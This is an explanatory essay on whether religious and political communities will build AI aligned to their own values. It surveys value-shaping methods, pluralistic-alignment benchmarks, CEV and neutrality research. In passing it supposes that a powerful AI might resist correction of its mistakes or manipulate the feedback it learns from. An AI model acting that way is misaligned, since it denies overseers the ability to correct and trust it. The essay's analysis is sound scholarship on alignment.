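# Will ideological communities build their own differently aligned AI systems?

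## What it means for a community to have its own AI

People who disagree about abortion, immigration or how to raise children mostly ask the same few chatbots about them. Suppose a parent, a pastor and a party activist each ask one of these chatbots whether abortion is ever right, and it lays out several positions without choosing one. The parent, who wanted something fit to read to a fourteen-year-old, thinks the answer treats a grave question as a matter of taste. The pastor notices that it doesn't mention God. The activist thinks its wording already concedes the other party's case. They want the chatbot to act on different values, so one answer can't satisfy all of them even though none of them has found a factual mistake.

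One way to deal with disagreement over how an AI should behave is for each group to have its own. Ideological communities might try this. These are religious, political or cultural groups whose members share values and can enforce them, for example through a school board, a religious court or the threat of expulsion. A community AI is an AI system that such a group has set to act on the group's values, by any technical means. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to act on intended values and instructions. The alignment target is the set of values, or the people's wishes, that the system ought to act on, and it is what the parent, the pastor and the activist disagree about.

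There is some evidence for the pastor's complaint. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 150 everyday moral questions and counted the answers that mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, about 8% did. One question asked what to do after making a lot of mistakes in the past year. By the researchers' count, 63% of ratings in a survey of US adults indicated that the reply was expected to include some religion. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a seven-step plan that scored zero, which seems a little harsh because the last line suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The researchers chose the 150 questions from a set of 343 because they had the widest mismatch between expectations and answers, which partly explains the size of the gap. It's also debatable whether survey expectations are the right standard.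 Respondents also expected religion in the answer to "How old is the universe?", though many believers would be satisfied with an answer that only gave the age.

Other people share the activist's perception of political slant. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. In the experiment behind *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call ChatGPT biased against their party, even when the experimenters had told them nothing about bias. These perceptions don't prove that the models are slanted, but they may still lead a group to look for another chatbot.

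The *AI Christian Benchmark*, published by the American evangelical organisation The Gospel Coalition, objects more generally that users can't tell "who decides between fact and value", or when a chatbot will speak with authority and when it will present all sides. Many people make these decisions, at different stages.

### Where a model's values come from

A developer first trains a very large network to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. This stage, by far the most expensive, produces a base model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that many of the people whose writing is used do not know they contributed. A base model is a poor adviser because it continues whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a manifesto.

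Fine-tuning changes how an existing model behaves by training it further, which costs much less than the original training. Developers usually train the model to imitate sample answers, then use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' opinions formed during this process. At intervals during training, they asked small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They trained one Llama model separately on two datasets, neither of which was assembled to teach a view on immigration. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first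 tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises in following instructions, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15 points.

Preference training on the standard datasets then changed little, because the paired answers differed mostly in style. The researchers had to write pairs that openly disagreed before the stances shifted much, and even then the result depended on the algorithm. So whoever chooses the sample answers also sets a good part of the model's values, perhaps without noticing. The experiment covered only models of up to eight billion parameters and did not establish how much the base training contributes.

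Some developers write a constitution, a set of principles they use to train or instruct a model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for its model, Claude. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses, and has released it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. A church or a political party could quickly rewrite it, but getting a model to follow the new version takes skill and money.

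*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains OpenAI's equivalent of such a document, argues that even a very clever model would not work out the right values without one: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. The little evidence on religious values is consistent with this. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) reports that agreement with a Christian worldview does not reliably emerge from a model's scale, its reasoning ability or standard safety training.

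The remaining influences act after training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a deployer (whoever offers the model to the public) gives the model before the user types anything. With retrieval, software searches a chosen library, such as a catechism or a party platform, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. An output filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. Developers deliberately layer these measures. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages that together limit the damage when one fails. A community that builds on a company's service can add its own layer but can't remove the company's.

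### The ladder of control

A community's options form a rough ladder, from keeping AI out to making all of it.

| Step | What the community controls | What it still borrows from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse: ban AI for members | Whether members use AI, as far as it can enforce the ban | Nothing, though members who break the ban get the developer's values whole |
| Filter: allow a general chatbot, block some topics or answers | What gets through | The content of every answer that gets through |
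| Prompt: write the system prompt, choose texts for retrieval | Point of view, tone and sources, within the developer's rules | The model, its fixed rules, and its habits wherever the prompt is silent |
| Fine-tune: train an existing model on the community's own examples | Habitual stances and manner | The base model's knowledge and skill, and any leanings that survive |
| Train from scratch: gather the text and make a base model | The values at every stage | Published methods, and usually a good deal of other people's text |

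Most groups will start with prompting, because it doesn't require training a model. But the company that made the model still sets the limits on what the model will do. Deployers and users can override OpenAI's defaults, including the model's point of view, but not its hard rules. A seminary could therefore prompt an OpenAI model to argue as a Calvinist, but it could not override the rule against helping to build a bomb.

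*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen et al., 2026) measured how far a short text can move a model towards a religious tradition. Five models answered 555 dilemmas written for seven traditions and a secular control. The conditions included no mention of the user's faith, a single line saying that the user was a practising adherent, and a one-page guide to counselling in that tradition. After each first answer, the simulated user pushed back. Two models, one of which was also among the five under test, scored the counsel from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would endorse). With the faith unstated, scores for the best-served and worst-served traditions differed by 0.55. The single line cut that gap to 0.31 and the guide cut it to 0.23. The line was enough to produce a faithful first answer, but answers held up better under pushback only with the guide. The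 researchers attached these texts to the user's messages, so a deployer with access to the system prompt might do better. Human reviewers competent in the tradition had checked the dilemmas for only three of the eight groups.

One of their cases shows what a community would be asking for. A practising Catholic must decide about medically assisted death on behalf of a dying father. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, knowing the user's faith, explains that the Church cannot approve it, describes palliative care as the faithful alternative and suggests calling a priest. This response scores +1. The user then asks the model to set the faith aside for a second and give the sensible view. The model does so and says that the father's choice would carry great weight. This second response scores −1.

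By the benchmark's standard, this is the worst possible collapse, but the user asked for it. The model behaved well if its alignment target is the user's wishes, but failed if the target is the tradition as its texts state it. A group that wants the model to keep to the texts here wants an AI that will sometimes overrule the group's own members. I suspect that many people who like the idea of "an AI for Catholics" have not decided whether it should follow the tradition or the user.

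Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than prompting does, and a group can do it without permission if it starts from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. No company can then revise or withdraw the community's copy. But fine-tuning may not always beat a good prompt. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, used both methods to make models respond like Russian or Ukrainian military bloggers, or like American partisans on Twitter. They then suppressed the models' knowledge of particular events, such as the massacre at Bucha, and asked for reactions to vague reports of them. Under either method, the models reacted much as the real community had. The Russian bloggers, for example, tended to dispute a report or look for another cause, while the Ukrainian ones more often suspended judgement or demanded evidence.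 The models had picked up each community's way of handling uncertain news, including its blind spots. A community that hopes to be guided by its best texts may not want a model that faithfully copies how its members argue online.

At higher steps, a community AI may also have a capability gap, meaning that it does worse than the best general model at ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause one. Bhatia and colleagues found no decline in their models' performance on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The gap is more likely to come from the base model available to a community, and it should be widest for a group that trains its own base model.

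Before customising a model, a community can compare the existing ones and choose the one that suits it best. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), the slides for the evangelical test, describes how seven scholars judged seven platforms on common questions about Christianity. The organisers expected little variation, but found that two platforms nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away and three gave pluralist answers. The most orthodox answers came from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, which suggests that a developer's home country is a poor guide to its model's theology.

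### Refuse, filter, rebuild

Religious groups have faced choices like these before. Heidi Campbell, a communication scholar at Texas A&M University, gave the standard account of how they make them in *When Religion Meets New Media* (2010), calling it the "religious-social shaping of technology". Campbell argues that devout communities usually negotiate with a new medium rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. To understand the outcome, one has to look at the community's history and tradition, its core values, the negotiation itself, and how members later talk about the technology to justify their decision. A community may accept the technology for chosen uses, reject some or all of it, reconfigure it, or even innovate by producing a special version.

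Quentin Schultze, reviewing the book in Christian Scholar's Review, picks out two Jewish examples. Koshernet is an internet service that blocks objectionable websites and emails. The Zomet Institute, which helps observant Jews apply religious law to modern life, made a phone in 2007 for Israeli soldiers on active duty. The phone scans its keypad every few seconds and dials the keys the caller has pressed, so pressing a key does not itself switch on a current on the Sabbath. The better-known kosher phone, a handset with rabbinical approval and few functions, is a similar product.

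Apart from plain acceptance, Campbell's outcomes reduce to three responses. A community can refuse a technology by banning it, filter it by restricting what it lets through, or rebuild it by making its own version. Refusing and filtering are the lowest steps of the AI ladder. Prompting and fine-tuning resemble Campbell's reconfiguring, and training from scratch is full innovation. All three count here as rebuilding, to very different degrees.

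Campbell's account fits political movements imperfectly, because it is based on Christian, Jewish and Muslim communities with fairly clear institutions, and a political movement may have nobody who can issue a ruling. Filtering also works less well on a chatbot than on the web. Koshernet can block a web page because it can detect the offending material. If the complaint is that a chatbot's answers leave religion out, as Wingate and colleagues measured, a filter has nothing to block. That pushes a dissatisfied community towards either refusing the chatbot or rebuilding it.

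Schultze doubts one part of Campbell's theory, that communities make new meanings as they negotiate. In the same cases, Schultze sees communities mostly applying old language and practices to new situations. If that is right, a group's record with print, radio and the internet should be a decent guide to what it will do with AI.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about community AI often switch between asking whether communities will want their own AI, whether they will be able to make it, and whether it would be good if they did. The first two questions call for predictions and the third for a recommendation.

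It is hard to tell whether a community wants its own AI. Steele Billings, president of the AI arm of Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, says in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* (2026) that Christians cannot afford to watch AI from the sidelines. His recommendation is weak evidence of what churchgoers will use. Many already seem to take their questions to ChatGPT, judging by the headline of Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* (2026). Dissatisfaction with general chatbots is not clear evidence either, because a community can try to change them instead of building its own. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* describes how Baylor and three other universities with religious ties or research interests have done this by testing the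 general models and publishing the results.

A community's ability to build its own AI depends on the step, from writing prompts to training a base model. A single congregation can do some of this. *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself* (Christianity Daily, 2026) describes Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo whose church members can consult an AI version of him at any hour. The social network Gab has its own chatbot, Arya. Neither case shows that a church or a political movement could train a competitive base model, and a group that can only write prompts depends on the model's provider, which may change its rules.

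The case for communities having their own AI starts with how poorly averaged values fit them. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that a model aligned with the averaged norms of the internet is misaligned with the particular wisdom of any close-knit community. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) proposes aligning models to communities as a middle course, because one universal set of values pushes minority norms aside and a separate model for every person costs too much. The proposal is part of research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI serve people with different values without averaging those values into one set. Pluralistic alignment does not require separate systems, since one model might serve many groups.

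One objection to communities having their own AI is the risk of value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes fixed for a very long time and shielded from revision. A sect could do this to its children with an AI that never concedes a point, but a single model used by everybody could do it to everyone at once, so the worry does not by itself favour either arrangement. Dennis Petri raises a more personal objection in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (2026), warning fellow Christians against technology tuned to their tribal biases and saying that they need tools that help them find out when they are wrong. Petri may well be right, but such chatbots may sell anyway, since there would be little reason to warn against them if nobody wanted one.

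## The case for shared models and common values

The parent, the pastor and the activist want different answers about abortion, but they may not need three AIs. Defenders of shared AI make two main arguments. The first is that people who disagree today still share some values, or would after enough thought, and that developers should align AI with those values. The second is that a single model can serve people who never agree, as long as it starts from a neutral position and lets each group adjust it. Work on common values is mostly philosophical, and its best-known proposal concerns an AI far more powerful than any chatbot. Companies already sell adjustable models, so researchers can test how well they work.

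### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, asked what a superintelligence should do if its programmers could make it do anything. He argued against giving it a list of moral principles, because he expected programmers to get some of them wrong, and a powerful enough AI might never let anyone correct the mistakes. He also thought that programmers, being "ordinary shmucks", deserved no more say than anyone else.

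His alternative starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. One contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his decision. Someone who hands him box B has followed what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would have chosen if he had known the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to all of humanity. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", with several further conditions:

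1. *Knew more.* The AI corrects people's factual mistakes, as with the boxes.
2. *Thought faster.* It works out what they would conclude with more time and more intelligence.
3. *Were more the people we wished we were.* Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a less hateful person. The AI leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
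4. *Had grown up farther together.* It models people as they would change through contact with one another, not as they would turn out alone in "a padded cell".
5. *Converge and cohere.* It looks for wishes on which these improved people agree. Where it can't predict what they would want, it leaves the options open.
6. *Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish.* People's improved wishes also govern the method. They settle which desires should count, and they can replace the whole procedure with something else.

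Agreement here depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. These rules might appeal to a devout minority, since its settled convictions would count for more than other people's mild dislike of them. But within two days of drafting the essay, he changed his mind and noted the change in the text. He came to see the rules as one arrangement humanity might choose rather than a fixed part of the starting procedure, so the minority couldn't be sure they would apply.

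One of Yudkowsky's two reasons for wanting a single target at the start was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over it. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one instead. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. The only advice he might take is advice that they would also have to follow: distrust your present opinions, work out what you would think if you knew more, and include everyone in the world. The programmers can accept this because they expect a wiser humanity to become Muslim, and the atheist can accept it because he expects a different result.

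Yudkowsky's other reason is that a procedure that starts with everyone could later decide to give each person or group their own AI. He thinks the reverse is impossible, because if people started with separate AIs, nobody would be able to redesign the rules between them. On this view, a world of community AIs might be a fine eventual outcome, but it would be dangerous to start with one.

The scheme has trouble with religious authority. Yudkowsky answers that if a scripture is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would recognise it, so believers lose nothing. Many believers would reply that God's law binds people whether or not an improved humanity would endorse it. He has little to offer someone who wants one morality to be "the law and the whole of the law" from the start: "I can only lift my hands helplessly".

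There are other reasons to doubt CEV, several of which Yudkowsky raised himself. Perhaps only a fifth of people care about being good, and the rest would write rules that exclude that fifth. Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, since choosing the rights would amount to taking over the world. At most he would allow a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but not steer it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, doubts that many people want to reflect on their values. Nobody knows how to carry out the calculation, which Yudkowsky admitted might be impossible or ill-defined. A developer in 2026 therefore can't use CEV to decide what to say to the pastor. The argument about fairness is more useful because it doesn't require superintelligence. It holds that a group shouldn't claim a privilege for its own values that it would refuse to everyone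 else's.

### Principles that people accept for different reasons

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made a less demanding proposal in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The task, in his view, is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the true morality and build it into AI, because even if somebody found it, many people would remain unconvinced and the AI would be imposing it on them.

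One way to find shared principles is through what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. A Catholic may condemn torture because every human being bears the image of God, and an atheist because of the suffering it causes. They can agree that an AI shouldn't help a torturer without settling which reason is right. Gabriel suggests that people across cultures might support human rights in this way. He also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, and voting or other methods of combining everyone's views.

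This approach requires much less of the AI than CEV does, and it lets believers keep their beliefs as they are. But it is likely to produce agreement on only a few things. Rawls was thinking about the basic institutions of a society, whereas people ask chatbots how to raise their children and whether a dying father may choose to end his life. A model can't work out from human rights alone how to counsel a Catholic about that choice. Gabriel's argument works best as a case for a small set of rules that every AI should follow, and it leaves open who decides everything else.

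### One model with adjustable settings

The large AI companies have ended up with something similar. OpenAI keeps its hard rules few and leaves the rest as defaults that users and deployers can change. Its moral reason is that training models to obey only instructions it thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, which people of every outlook will have to use.

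A model may adopt a warmer tone or give shorter answers when the conversation suggests that a user wants this, but its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity change only when someone explicitly asks. Under this policy, a chatbot that guesses from a few remarks that its user is a Baptist shouldn't start presenting Baptist doctrine as settled fact, but a Baptist school could instruct it to answer from a Baptist point of view.

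How far the school could go is less clear. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that ChatGPT is objective by default, especially on topics where political, cultural or ideological views compete, and that its personal settings "don't change the facts", only how the chatbot communicates them. In its 2026 account, OpenAI allows for a user who wants "a different factual stance", if the request is explicit. The difference would matter to a school that teaches that the earth is a few thousand years old. OpenAI sets a stricter standard for itself than for its customers, and has promised never to use system prompts to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also admits that its models don't yet fully behave as it intends.

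Anthropic wants Claude to show what it calls "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) reported means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Claude should write a good speech for an activist who supports abortion rights and also for one who opposes them. Anthropic publicised the policy while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", so it had commercial as well as principled reasons to look fair. Anthropic now says that its constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so even a company with a single written character for its AI has found that one version doesn't suit every job.

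Communities have a practical reason to share a model, since sharing gives them the developer's best one. A congregation that customises ChatGPT or Claude can get better answers about God without accepting worse help with homework and accounts.

### Three kinds of pluralism

"Serving many views" can mean several things, and a model may succeed at one while failing at another. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and sort the goals into three kinds:

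- *Overton pluralism* means showing the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as respectable.
- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a chosen viewpoint.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as people in some population give it.

They illustrate these with a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer presents the case for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving them as they are. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, reasons from that priority. A distributional model, asked many times, chooses each option in proportion to the share of residents who support it.

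A survey question used in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) illustrates the distributional goal. It asked how much priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. Of the people surveyed, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% were against it. If a model were asked the question 1,000 times, it would match the public by giving these answers about 538, 340, 82 and 39 times (the total is 999 because of rounding). A model that always gives the most popular answer would say "top priority" all 1,000 times, which is 462 too many, so about 46% of its answers would have to change to match the public.

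Matching a national average is also poor evidence that a model accurately represents the communities within the nation. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do, so half of everybody prefers it. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still get the overall figure right, but it would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

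Jo fine-tuned a very small Llama model to match survey answers. On questions it had not seen, its average distance from the real distribution of opinion was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model across the whole dataset. But the method can have odd side effects. When Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost its ability to write creatively. Pollsters may want a model whose answers vary as the public's do, but such a model would be a strange source of advice. A religious believer who asks the same moral question twice doesn't want a secular answer one of those times because part of the public holds that view.

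With their neutral defaults, the companies aim for something like Overton pluralism, while a community that wants a model to express its own views needs steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may change its answer when given a group's name but base the new answer on a stereotype. Among the studies that met their criteria, they found none that tested Overton pluralism within a subgroup. Catholics, for example, disagree with one another, and a model that answers "as a Catholic" could hide those disagreements.

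### Can one model follow thousands of communities?

CommunityBench, a test that Lin and Wei published in January 2026, tries to measure steerability across 6,919 communities on Reddit, where members post in topic-based forums and vote on each other's comments. For each forum, GPT-4o summarised the 50 most popular posts into a profile of the members' shared values and outlook. Lin and Wei then took real posts, selected about four contrasting comments on each, and used the votes to estimate which comment the community liked best and how its support was divided among them.

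Seventeen models received the profiles and four tasks: pick the comment the community preferred, predict how support was spread across the comments, write a reply in the community's style, and identify which community produced a given pattern of votes.

The results were poor. DeepSeek-V3 was the best model at picking the preferred comment, and it was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Predicting the spread was even harder, with a top score of 0.17 on a scale where 1 means that a model ranked the comments in the right order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o did much better at naming the community, with 84%, but it did nearly as well without the votes. It was probably relying on the subject and vocabulary, so its score is little evidence that it had learned what the members valued.

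DeepSeek-R1 had the most worrying combination of scores. The AI judges rated it best by a wide margin at writing like a member of the community, but it chose the comment members preferred only 32% of the time. A shared model could fool a community by sounding right to an outsider while getting the group's judgement wrong.

These results don't rule out one model serving many groups. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. A Reddit forum has no catechism or elders, and a comment there may get votes for being funny or early as much as for expressing a shared value. The models also did better when they saw the forum's raw conversations instead of only a summary, which fits Kadous and colleagues' finding that a page of guidance works better than a line.

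Small communities got the worst results, which is a problem for the shared-model case because they are the least able to build anything better. A separate AI wouldn't necessarily help them. It would probably start from the same base models, which lack the same information about the group, and the group would have to supply the missing texts either way. Lin and Wei also fine-tuned one small model on the preferences of many communities. It predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than a model given only a description of each person. This is some evidence that training works better than prompting, but all the groups shared a single model.

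### Whether a default can be neutral

The main objection to sharing a model is that someone has to choose its starting point, and no starting point is free of values. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves an answer that supplies the plan and marks as a violation one that begins by raising ethical questions. The policy is defensible, but many pastors would prefer the second answer. Similarly, presenting abortion as a question on which reasonable people differ means rejecting both the view that it is plainly murder and the view that it is plainly a woman's right. Gloo, the church technology company, calls this kind of default "Procedural Secularism".

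People who distrust the values also ask who chose them. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, introduces readers of the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, to the ethicists who shape Claude. The remark in the headline would be ordinary in a philosophy seminar, but a religious reader may well take it as proof that the ethicists are biased against religious views.

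LaCroix (2026) makes the objection more general in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, arguing that we should ask whether an AI is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", because it makes no sense to ask whether it is aligned in the abstract. LaCroix borrows the idea of a principal from economics, where it means someone who delegates a task to an agent, and points out that an AI has many principals with conflicting interests, including people who are affected by it but never use it. These conflicts should grow as a model becomes more general and serves more kinds of people. That counts against a single model for everyone, but a shared model could still adopt LaCroix's remedy, which is institutions through which affected communities can contest how an AI behaves. Such institutions are currently weak. OpenAI has held feedback sessions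 with groups across the political spectrum, but its own staff approve the final rules.

Defenders of shared models can grant most of this. OpenAI says that deciding what counts as helpful and safe involves "inherently value-laden decision-making". Their best reply is that a default can be fair without being free of values, provided that people on opposing sides can accept it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this with surveys. It considers all the possible answers to a contested question and discards any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

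The researchers tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Some answers argued for one side. Others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, one-sided answers scored about 0.75 with people who shared their view and below 0.5 with people who opposed it. The balanced answers scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side, less than 10% below the score for answers that took the participant's side. The models' ordinary answers scored lower than the balanced ones, and four of the five models leaned liberal, so the companies have not yet achieved the neutrality that the experiment suggests is possible.

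Stray and colleagues treat the lost approval as a rough measure of how tempted people would be to switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. The temptation looks small on most issues, but on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side. Some participants rejected balance altogether. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Averages over 20 issues may therefore understate the demand for separate AIs among groups that care most about one or two of them. The participants were also rating single answers from an unnamed model, which is different from choosing a chatbot for a family or a school. Stray and colleagues don't want every AI to be neutral, and accept that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy. They ask for several widely used models that people who disagree with one another still trust.

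## The case for many AIs with different values

Stray and colleagues would be satisfied with a few widely trusted models alongside advocates' chatbots. Other researchers want many AIs with different values to be the norm. They expect people to keep disagreeing however good AI becomes, so they think it is a mistake to look for one way for AI to behave that everybody will accept. Some technologists add that separate AIs are coming anyway, because no developer can stay far ahead of its rivals.

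### Disagreement that doesn't go away

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument in *Societal and technological progress* (2025). Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would end up agreeing if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They find this assumption in much alignment research, and their main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). They compare the axiom to Euclid's rule about parallel lines. A mathematician who replaces that rule gets a different but consistent geometry, such as that of a sphere. They want to see what AI safety looks like without the convergence axiom.

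They drop it because some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is weaker evidence against CEV than they suggest, because nobody has observed people who know everything relevant, and CEV leaves options open where people's improved wishes don't agree. But these disagreements matter to a developer, whose customers are people as they are now.

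Leibo and colleagues picture society as a patchwork quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty, rather than looking for a moral truth for AI to learn. In their account, courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise hold the quilt together. Politicians from opposing parties, for example, can debate and pass laws without sharing values, as long as they follow the rules of the chamber. The researchers call their approach the appropriateness framework because they think an AI should likewise behave as its setting requires.

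They also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the philosophy. A comedy writer may want a mildly offensive joke from an assistant, but a customer asking for technical support doesn't. A model that can't distinguish these settings has to follow the stricter standard in both, so its answers are bland everywhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, because the model lacks information about its setting and permission to act on it. This fairly describes what annoyed the pastor and the activist, since laying out several positions on abortion is a safe way to answer a stranger.

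The argument shows that behaviour should vary with context, but one adjustable model could do that too. Leibo and colleagues accept this, and would allow a single general model as the starting point, with its provider keeping basic safety rules and other developers adapting it. They therefore disagree with the big companies less than the metaphors suggest, and mainly about who chooses the model's settings.

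### Four principles, applied to a school

They propose four design principles. Suppose a Catholic school wants an assistant for its pupils:

- *Contextual grounding* means giving the assistant much more information about its situation. It might know that the user is fourteen, that the question comes from a religion class and that it is Lent. The obvious cost is privacy, which Leibo and colleagues hope to protect by, for example, processing data on the user's own device.
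- *Community customization* lets the school decide how the assistant behaves, within limits that the wider society sets. It could explain abortion from the standpoint of Catholic teaching.
- *Continual adaptation* means that the assistant keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release. If teachers keep objecting to its tone on some subject, the tone changes.
- *Polycentric governance* divides authority among several overlapping centres, each with a defined job. The pupil might choose the length of answers, the school the religious viewpoint, the model's developer the rule against bomb-making, and a regulator the rules on children's data.

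These principles can conflict. A bishop who likes the second may dislike the third, since pupils' reactions could gradually soften the doctrine. Polycentric governance should settle such conflicts, but Leibo and colleagues don't explain which authority should win when two claim the same decision. They also consider that a powerful AI might manipulate the feedback it learns from. They propose building decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but this is more of a goal than a method.

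They expect to be accused of relativism, and reply that norms may differ from place to place while the methods for managing conflict can still be studied rigorously. They also rely on widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. This reply works reasonably well for morals but less well for facts, because they also treat standards of evidence as products of culture and deny that we should expect convergence on any kind of question. They later concede that better information can resolve some disputes, and they need that concession because a court or legislature can't do much to manage conflict if each side's AI supplies its own facts.

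### Shared models, adapted by many institutions

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, adopt the four principles and add institutions to carry them out. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Krier also worked on the quilt paper. They use "positive alignment" to mean AI that helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm. They think a central authority could perhaps manage harm prevention, but that what makes a life good depends on local knowledge no central authority has. They therefore expect any central definition of a good life to end in paternalism or worse.

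In their scheme, different developers and outside pressures produce a range of base models, so that one company's values don't shape everything built later. Charities, professional bodies and local groups then work out their members' values and turn them into an "alignment wrapper", which is applied by middleware, software that sits between a model and its user. A parent could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity, and somebody else could download a free-speech module from FIRE, an American campaign group. Auditors would test whether each product upholds the values on its label, and common technical standards would let differently aligned AIs interact.

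This division of labour is attractive because the parent wouldn't have to write a constitution and the charity wouldn't have to train a model. But it is mostly a proposal, and Laukkonen and colleagues admit that few such institutions have operated at scale. They expect most of the experiments to use open-weight models, because a company can limit what others do with a closed one. They report that OpenAI consulted more than a thousand people about its rules and then rejected some of the resulting proposals as too risky, including custom political content. The activist might therefore need an open-weight model, even if the school could manage with a closed one.

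### Will rival groups have equally good AI?

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, thinks that AIs with different values are emerging without anybody designing that variety. He writes in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that "many models from many factions" have reached similar capabilities and none has a huge lead, so he expects a balance of power between groups of people working with their AIs, rather than one AI that rules everybody. In a December 2023 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, he imagined that each civilisation might eventually crowdfund and run its own AI. He expected at least American and Chinese versions, and then an Indian one. The host, Nathan Labenz, replied that this kind of political analysis fits a future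 in which AI does not become overwhelmingly powerful, and that he wasn't at all confident that such a future would happen.

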